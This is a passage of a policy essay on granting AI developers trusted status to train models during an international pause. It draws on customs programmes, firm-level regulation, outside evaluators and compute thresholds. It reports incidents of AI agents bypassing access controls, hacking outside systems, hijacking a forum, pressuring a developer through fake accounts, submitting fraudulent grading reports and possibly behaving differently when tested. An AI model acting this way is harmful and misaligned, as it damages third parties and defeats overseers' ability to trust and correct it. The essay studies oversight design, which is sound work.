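Micro, small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of all businesses. In developed economies they account for 36% of exports and 41% of imports, according to the WCO's *No Trader Left Behind*. Yet few of them take part in AEO programmes, according to *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programmes*, which the International Chamber of Commerce wrote with the WCO and the World Trade Organization. The obstacles small firms face in international trade include a lack of finance, skills and awareness, and too few staff to deal with complicated rules.

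Much of the cost of joining is also fixed. The bicycle importer has to complete the questionnaire, improve its records and secure its warehouse whether it receives five containers a year or five thousand. If it receives only five, faster clearance may never save enough to cover this cost.

The EU already adapts some of the standards to the size of the business, and the new customs code requires officials to consider small firms' circumstances. The 2025 edition of the SAFE Framework extends the programme to micro-sized firms. These measures don't remove the fixed costs, but a small firm can avoid many of them by hiring a customs agent that has the status. If the three hospitals relied on an approved developer in the same way, they would depend on a company that might also be a competitor. This matters for whether trusted status would entrench the leading AI labs.

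### Trust and Check

The EU has created a second, more demanding status. The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026) reported that the EU's customs reform, which includes the new code, entered into force in September 2026. Most of the code applies a year later. Importers, exporters and some customs agents will then be able to apply to become "Trust and Check" traders if they have done regular customs business for at least two years. Customs will look at their data for the previous three years before deciding.

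A Trust and Check trader must give customs electronic access to its records and provide data on the movement of its goods as close to real time as technically possible. In exchange, it can carry out certain checks itself and release its own goods without waiting for an officer, unless another law requires approval first. It can also pay its duties later. The rules on releasing goods apply only from July 2028, so nobody yet knows how traders will use them.

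The reform also addresses some of the weaknesses the auditors found. Customs must review each ordinary AEO in depth at least every three years, and each Trust and Check trader at least every two, with a site visit each time. If a Trust and Check trader moves to another EU country, that country must reassess it. A new EU Customs Authority can investigate a trader when there are signs of non-compliance and recommend that the national service suspend it. If the national service doesn't do enough, the European Commission can call for suspension or revocation by a set date. Under an international pause, governments would probably resist giving an outside body this much power over their leading developers.

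Under the code, a customs agent with Trust and Check status can use that status for an unapproved client only if the agent acts in its own name, which makes it jointly responsible for the client's obligations. A regulator could impose a similar condition on an AI developer that trains models for others.

The law firm King & Spalding expects the new status to favour a fairly small group of well-organized traders with plenty of resources (*Europe Council and Parliament agree on EU customs reform*). Ordinary AEO status will remain for companies that can't or don't want to open their systems to customs. The EU will have two levels of trust, and traders that let officials see more will get more freedom.

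### Why customs can tolerate mistakes

If customs approves an untrustworthy trader, officers can still open the trader's containers at the port. Many of the likely offences, such as underpaid duty or mislabelled parts, do limited harm that the authorities can partly put right. Smuggled weapons are an exception, and terrorism was one of the reasons for creating the programme. But customs doesn't have to rely on the trader's status to stop them, because it can inspect any shipment that looks suspicious.

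A training run takes place inside a data centre, often the developer's own, and doesn't pass through a port. By the time the regulator learns of a problem, the model may already exist and somebody may have copied it.

Customs can also learn more from its failures than a regulator of frontier AI could. If 1% of the EU's 18,210 approved traders were dishonest, customs would have about 180 to find, and could use the ones it caught to improve its screening. If a regulator approved ten frontier developers and each had an independent 1% chance of training a catastrophically dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10%, and the regulator would have almost no earlier failures to learn from. The customs precedent is therefore more useful for large numbers of small, similar runs, such as those of the hospitals, than for the few runs near the limit of what a pause allows.

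## What trusted status would require of an AI developer

Before approving AI developers, a regulator would have to decide what to examine. Customs officers examine a trader's accounts and warehouses to see whether the trader controls its own business. Nobody has settled what would show that a company can safely train a powerful model, but there is a well-developed argument for examining the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, and should depend less on the properties of particular models or on how people use them. The proposal is about which companies a law should cover, so its argument needs some testing before it can support a rule about which companies may train models.

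### Why regulate the company

Some of the dangers that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan have little to do with any model's properties. A developer might fail to guard a new training method, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build powerful models. It might hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent this. Other dangers come from combinations of models. Suppose a developer has one model that can carry out long tasks by itself but contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains such information. Neither may be very dangerous alone, so the danger depends on how well the developer keeps them apart.

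Companies also change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, advanced through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while answering, not through a much larger training run. A law that identified dangerous models by the size of the training run would have started to go out of date almost at once. Officials can more easily keep track of the companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten of them in the United States.

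They compare an AI developer to a bank. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it riskier, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American law regulates drugs one by one but regulates many financial services through the institutions that offer them.

The sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal leaves open what such a developer would have to do. At the mild end, the developer would only disclose its riskiest activities. At the strict end, the government would supervise it like a nuclear power plant, with a licence for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

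A company might try to avoid coverage by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that with so few companies at the frontier a sham would be obvious. They concede that if dangerous abilities spread to smaller firms, their approach would be inadequate on its own, and that they have no very good answer for the rest of the industry. But the leading companies would still create distinctive risks, so the law would have to cover them.

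### When the rule grants permission

Much of this also applies to a permission rule. If stolen methods and saboteurs are real risks, a regulator should assess them before it lets a company train. This is especially important during a pause, when a thief could obtain a model that nobody may legally build.

The $1 billion trigger is not a suitable test for trusted status. Heavy spending is not evidence that a company is careful, and the three hospitals would fail the test without having done anything wrong.

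A developer might also use its corporate structure to win permission, by putting forward the subsidiary with the cleanest record and doing its riskier research in another, with the same staff and chips serving both. Common-control tests would help here too if the regulator used them to extend the vetting to affiliated companies. The regulator would then have to decide how much a sister company's misconduct should count, a question on which the Wisconsin Project and the US government disagreed in the case of Shanghai Hua Hong NEC.

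Smaller firms pose less of a problem here than they did for Ball and Ramakrishnan, because during a pause a firm without trusted status still needs an individual licence or a permitted class of training run that fits its work. The regulator still has to catch firms that train in secret, as it would under any pause.

Trusted status could discourage developers from looking for dangerous properties in their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law applying only to models with known dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. A developer that could lose its trusted status by finding something alarming would have the same reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that the main task of early regulation is to help governments understand the risks. A regulator can start collecting reports while it knows very little, but it must be able to tell safe developers from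 unsafe ones before it grants trusted status.

### The White House Accord

The leading American companies have already agreed to something like firm-level auditing. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. An independent committee of the board should hear from all of them and make sure that problems get fixed.

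The accord's design resembles a customs audit, but it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". A company that fails its audit under the accord may keep training, whereas under trusted status it would have to stop. That would give both the company and the auditor much more reason to argue about what counts as failure.

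### Criteria, and what would prove them

A regulator could draw criteria from the accord, the Validated End-User programme and customs practice, but it would be harder to choose evidence that a careless developer could not easily produce.

| Criterion | Evidence a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|
| Security | Hired attackers try to copy the model parameters and training methods, and fail; access records and staff checks are complete |
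| Incident record | Full logs, a search of them that an outsider can repeat, and the dates on which each incident happened, came to light and became public |
| Internal controls | Cases in which a control stopped work or a warning changed a decision; results of tests with deliberately planted faults |
| Outside evaluators | Access close to an employee's, a contract the developer cannot cancel at will, and an unredacted report to the regulator |
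| Reporting | Past reports that agree with the raw records and with the accounts of outsiders |

Tests by hired attackers provide decent evidence of security, although a failed break-in proves only that those people failed in the time they had. The security must also hold against the developer's own models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI marked as critical one incident in which a model looking up public data ended up changing live systems.

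That was one of 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026. In another, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning beforehand included doubts about whether this was ethical. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. It learned of three of the four June cases it published that week only in August or September.

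Ranking developers by the number of incidents they admit to would be a mistake, because the number depends on how hard they look. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A regulator that had asked only for known incidents in July would therefore have received an honest but incorrect answer. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

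The wider search also depended on AI. Automated filters flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for any human team to read, so Claude reviewed them. Forlini describes a case from 6 October in which a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A regulator would want people, or at least a different company's model, to repeat part of any such search.

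To avoid punishing developers who look for their own mistakes, a regulator could copy HMRC, which usually lets a trader keep its status after reporting its own mistake. But a wrong tariff code does little damage, whereas an AI incident could be serious enough that the developer should lose its status, however promptly it reported the problem.

Written policies are weak evidence of internal controls. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. A regulator could therefore ask for past warnings from staff and find out what happened to each. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists failures that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive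 resources and a production training run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing these, but an inspector who had read only its procedures would probably have missed both. A better test than reading procedures is to plant a fault, such as an unapproved run, and time how long it takes somebody to notice.

### How independent the evaluators are

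Outside evaluators can check most of the other criteria, so their access and independence matter a great deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications but can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

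Anthropic used that power within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that in November the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. During a pause, that is a respectable reason to keep information from the public, but not from the regulator.

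When Amodei proposed the arrangement in September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff, its people had close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. The last objection is the most serious for trusted status, since an evaluator that might lose its access has a reason to be lenient with the company. A regulator could remove much of the problem by choosing the evaluator and making access a condition of the authorization.

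Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would go further. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Kimball argue that the government must at first do this kind of auditing itself, because no independent market for it exists yet. The government could later approve private firms to do the audits, but would keep the power to step in when they failed.

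METR's record suggests that even an evaluator without legal authority can be useful, because it raised two disputes that a regulator relying on Anthropic's word alone would not have heard about. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

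Reports from people outside the industry are another check. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). A regulator could ask some of those organizations what happened and compare their answers with the developer's reports.

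### Whether a good record predicts the next run

Trusted status assumes that a developer with a good record will also train its next model safely. METR's review of a different part of Anthropic's August risk report gives reason to doubt this. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

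This finding is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on past performance. If nothing terrible has happened because the models were too weak, a regulator can learn little from a clean record about the next model, which the developer will usually train to be stronger. METR's review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Better access might have made the reviewers more or less confident in the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version had already led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

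Anthropic also relies partly on its own record. Its *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think the latest ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone knowing. The report lists as one limitation that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A developer can follow the same procedures for years and still get a model that behaves in a new way.

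Models from the same developer can differ greatly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately turned on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested. If they detected the test, the better results would be poor evidence of how they behave when they aren't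 being tested.

Testing each new model would solve the problem if the tests were reliable. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra supports outside evaluation but worries that people are talking about "auditing" before there is anything solid to audit.

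A developer's record is better evidence about its people than about its models. A developer that has reported accurately for several years and fixed its faults quickly will probably keep doing so under the same management. After its incidents, OpenAI made the kinds of fixes a customs officer would look for: it kept models off the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation.

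But management can change its mind. ARI claims that all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped safety promises within two years. It gives no examples, so the claim alone would be weak grounds for refusing anyone trusted status. In at least one fairly clear case, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. The change appears in a critic's list of disappointments with Anthropic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as delaying Mythos and putting strict biological safeguards on its models.

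Both may be right about the company's character, but a regulator would have approved Anthropic partly because of a promise the company was free to withdraw. The regulator could write such promises into the authorization, so that a developer would need its consent to drop one. A developer might then make fewer promises, but the regulator could rely on the ones that remained.

### Suspending a run in progress

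Customs services generally let a suspended trader finish the procedures it has started. A suspended AI developer should by default have to stop any training run already under way, because the finished model may itself be the harm the pause exists to prevent. American officials have so far stepped in only after training. In June 2026, according to ARI, they in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI wants a clear legal procedure for restricting deployment, but by then someone can already steal the model or use it inside the company.

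Besides halting the run, a suspended developer should have to keep all its logs and stop using, copying or moving the model's saved parameters, except in tests that the regulator approves. Developers save parameters at intervals, and a copy saved late in a run may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Since a restart counts as part of the same run, the terms would also have to specify that the original permission doesn't cover resuming it.

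The direct cost of a halt is moderate. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen. If they last four years, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about $640,000 of their value, or less if they can do other permitted work. With 100,000 chips, the loss would be $64 million, which might tempt a developer to keep quiet about a problem.

A regulator could reduce that temptation by matching the response to the fault. For a late report, it might block new runs but let the current one continue. It would halt the run at once if it doubted the developer's security, reports or control over the model. It could also promise to decide within days whether the run may resume. The developer would probably still bear the cost of waiting, but it could plan for a delay of known length.

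### A list with one name on it

The most extreme form of trusted status would belong to a single institution. A 2023 proposal would make a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The consortium would be highly secure and focused on safety, and its members would share the benefits. Other developers could still train narrow models, presumably including the hospitals' tumour detector.

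The consortium would have some advantages over a list of approved companies. With no competitor about to overtake it, it could delay or abandon a training run without losing a market. Governments could concentrate their inspectors and best security in one place. If some research on controlling advanced AI requires studying an advanced system, it is probably better for one careful laboratory to build that system than for ten rivals to build their own.

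The main objection is that if nobody knows how to control a system, it is equally dangerous whoever builds it. A government laboratory with excellent security could lose control of it just as a start-up could. This makes the limit hard to set. If it is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the consortium can't be sure either. An exemption would also be hard to defend in public, because people may accept a safety limit that applies to everyone more readily than one that a favoured group is allowed to exceed.

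The consortium's defenders can answer that the danger is a matter of probability, and that a patient team with no rivals is more likely to stop when something looks wrong. That is plausible if warning signs appear in time and the team recognizes them, but if Cotra is right about the state of the science, nobody can yet count on that. A trusted company that wants to train near the limit has the same problem, and competition may make it less willing to stop.

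## Classes of training run defined by compute, data or purpose

A regulator that permits a class of training runs doesn't have to judge developers, but it must define the class to cover only runs whose results will be acceptable whoever owns them. MIRI's draft agreement defines permitted runs mostly by the amount of computation they use, with some exceptions based on purpose.

### The bands in the MIRI draft

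Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone may carry out a training run of less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Training a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires an individual licence, and anything larger is banned. For post-training, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. The lowest band is the only permitted class of run, because it is the only one in which a run is allowed on the basis of its size alone.

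An earlier version treated the middle band more like a class. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a developer go ahead if the international agency had not responded within 30 days of the developer's report. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, though governments could appeal against excessive delays. In the current version, a run cannot go ahead unless American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing.

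Both versions allow carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the later version also changes how they are granted. In the earlier one, a carve-out needed two-thirds of a 15-member council, so ten governments could have approved it over the objections of both the United States and China. In the later one, the agreement's technical body can grant a carve-out itself, and either of those two countries can veto it. A carve-out can presume approval for runs in the middle band. It can also allow supervised runs above the ban threshold, and the article sets no upper limit on their size.

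In the middle band, inspectors must check the training code as well as the size of the run. They compare the code against a list of approved techniques that the technical body maintains. A developer that invents a more efficient training method cannot use it above 10²² FLOP until the technical body adds it to the list.

### Estimating a run's size in advance

The developer of a language model can estimate the size of a run before starting it, using the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

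| New model | Estimated size (FLOP) | Treatment under the MIRI draft | Time on 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | No permission needed | 3.4 hours |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | Individual licence | 2 days |
| 30 billion parameters, 5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²³ | Individual licence | 3 weeks |
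| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Ban | 5 months |

These answers are for models trained from scratch. If a developer instead trained an existing model with 30 billion parameters on another 5 trillion tokens, the run would use the same amount of compute but would be nine times the limit for post-training. The run with 7 billion parameters would be just inside that limit.

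The ban would affect many developers besides the largest companies. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI puts the near-frontier models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

A developer can also estimate the size from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover both approaches. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It proposes using their geometric mean.

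For the 30-billion-parameter run in the table, a hardware estimate 1.4 times higher than the formula's would be 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the geometric mean of the two would be about 1.06 × 10²⁴. The formula's estimate would be below the ban's threshold, and the other two figures would be above it. Erben and colleagues were writing about the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. They reason that errors of this size matter little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But under a ban, many developers would plan their runs to finish just below the limit, so a regulator would have to choose one method and stick to it.

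A definition based on compute would also have to specify what counts as an operation. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so a developer might train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and argue that each operation should count for less. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### What belongs in the count

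Suppose a developer trains the model with 7 billion parameters by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", here the model with 70 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Running the teacher over the same 2 trillion tokens takes another 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token because this step doesn't update the teacher's parameters. Training the teacher originally took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The regulator could therefore count 8.4 × 10²² FLOP for training the small model alone, 3.6 × 10²³ if it adds running the teacher, or 6.7 × 10²⁴ if it also adds the teacher's original training. The last total is well over the ban's threshold.

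Erben and colleagues would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training material specific to that model, including the teacher's outputs in a case like this. They would leave out datasets other developers could reuse. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything spent on a project except work done only to reduce risks to society and whatever went into making open resources that already existed. The teacher's original training would then count if the developer had done it for this project, but not if the teacher was a model anyone could download. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, would trace the computation back through data preparation and any earlier models to the point where a human had significantly changed the material.

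The MIRI draft counts any process that optimizes a model's parameters, but leaves many details to unwritten annexes. During a pause, Aguirre's rule would be safer but would catch many harmless models. Under that rule, if the three hospitals used a large general model to label their scans, they would have to count all the computation used to train it. If the regulator ignored the models that new ones learn from, companies that already had powerful models could transfer those models' abilities to new ones whose own training used little computation. One compromise would be to treat learning from a pre-pause model as post-training of that model, subject to the lower limit for post-training.

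Data written by other models causes a similar problem. Generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a paper by the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. The AI Act counts this computation, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks, and the attempts can take far more compute than the learning. By Erben and colleagues' figures, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. A regulator that applied 6ND to the learning alone would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, since the practice games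 depended on how well the program played at that stage.

Abandoned runs are harder to classify. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 and, over slightly different periods, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap between final runs and everything else is probably smaller in FLOP.

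If the regulator counted the compute from every failed run towards a model's total, it would discourage careful testing at small scale. If it counted none, a developer could make twenty runs just below the limit and keep the best one, or train two models separately and merge them. Erben and colleagues note that some developers already merge branches of the same training process, and that merging two models does not add their abilities together, though their FLOP may be added together. For a pause, it seems reasonable to exclude failed experiments from a model's own total but require developers to declare the larger ones. When a run crashes and the developer repeats two days of work from a saved copy, the lost work should count if it has any effect on the final parameters. The hardware estimate will include it either way.

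A developer could also train one model in many small runs, each on different data. Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft set limits per run and have no rule on whether successive runs on the same model add up. A hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would total 9 × 10²³ FLOP, yet on a literal reading none of them would need permission. Treating restarts as part of one run only partly solves this, because the developer could argue that training on law and later training on chemistry are different processes. The AI Act avoids the problem by counting the cumulative computation behind a model, and a pause agreement should probably do the same.

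### How well compute predicts what a model can do

Even a perfect count of the computation used in training would measure a model's ability only indirectly. For pre-training, the two are closely related. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger runs produced better text prediction. The relationship is weaker for average performance across many practical tasks, and computation does not reliably predict performance on any particular task.

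Reinforcement learning has made this worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. On hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training, although o1 also spent longer on each answer. Using the same computation for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Epoch AI also estimated that the computation used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training.

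MIRI's lower limit for post-training is a sensible precaution against this. It is strict for very large models and generous for smaller ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of post-training for Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is only 1% of its pre-training compute but more than three times what the draft would allow. A developer that had pre-trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP could use another 10% on post-training. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training used at most about 10% as much compute as training GPT-4o.

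Erben and colleagues would also let developers omit techniques from detailed tracking if they together account for less than 20% of a model's training computation, unless the regulator asks about them. This rule is meant to save paperwork, but it would be risky here because it would have let a developer omit the training that made o1 so much better than GPT-4o.

Results are easier to predict when the training method is already known. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. The researchers first compared methods in runs of up to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some became unstable beyond that. They combined the best choices into one recipe, fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a longer run and used it to predict the next 8,000. They describe the recipe's results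 as predictable. But a regulator can learn little about one recipe from a curve fitted to another, which is a reason to combine a limit on FLOP with a list of approved techniques.

Better algorithms make any fixed compute limit more permissive each year. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three a year, and adds that recent data suggest a much faster decline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for this effect directly and identified models that matched earlier ones with less computation. At a factor of three, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 achieves what 3 × 10²⁴ did a year earlier, when MIRI published its draft. DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI treated as near the state of the art in August 2025, took roughly that much computation to train. To keep the ban at the same level of ability for two years, governments would have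 to lower its threshold to about 10²³ FLOP. The top of the free band would fall to about 10²¹, which sixteen H100s could reach in less than a day.

MIRI proposes to slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given ability by restricting research on algorithms and by allowing only approved techniques above 10²² FLOP. If that worked, training compute would predict a model's ability much better during a pause than it does now. But nobody would check the techniques used in runs below 10²² FLOP, and someone who found a much more efficient method would have good reason to keep it secret.

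The count also leaves out computation after training, although a model can do better if it has more time to reason or better tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit, might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it tried each problem many times or reasoned at greater length, though these figures are an illustration rather than a measurement. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the computation used to train a model and to run it. This might describe a finished product well, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run can't know how much computation people will later use to run the model, especially if anyone can download it. The expense of long reasoning gives some protection for a while, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*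 argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

### The case for keeping compute limits

Defenders of compute limits accept much of this criticism. They mainly reply that other measures are worse or, like tests of a finished model, come too late. A developer must reserve its chips before training, so it can state the approximate size of a run in advance, and a regulator can compare that figure across companies. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to keep appearing in the most expensive models, so it still thinks a run's compute can identify models that deserve scrutiny. Ansari also considers training compute a useful first screen.

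Reasoning training has weakened a point made in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), that developers spent little on fine-tuning compared with pre-training. Heim and Koessler also thought that the exact details of measurement were not critical while the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. Those details would matter more during a pause, because the largest legal runs would stop growing and many would gather just under the limit.

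The argument that compute is a good first screen supports a coverage rule better than a permission rule. Under a coverage rule, officials examine models above the line more closely, and they may have other ways to catch a dangerous model below it. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody reviews training runs in MIRI's free band, so the line has to be low enough to be safe even if compute predicts danger poorly. MIRI's evidence is that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, which it says could change. It also admits that the ban is a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins.

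A limit that needs frequent changes works only if officials are willing to make them. The EU set its threshold in 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that dozens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP so that officials could concentrate on the most advanced models. A pause agency with too few inspectors would face the same pressure to raise its limits, even as better algorithms gave it reason to lower them. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

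### Classes defined by data

A regulator can also set different rules for training runs according to the type of data used. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because a fairly small model trained on such data might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

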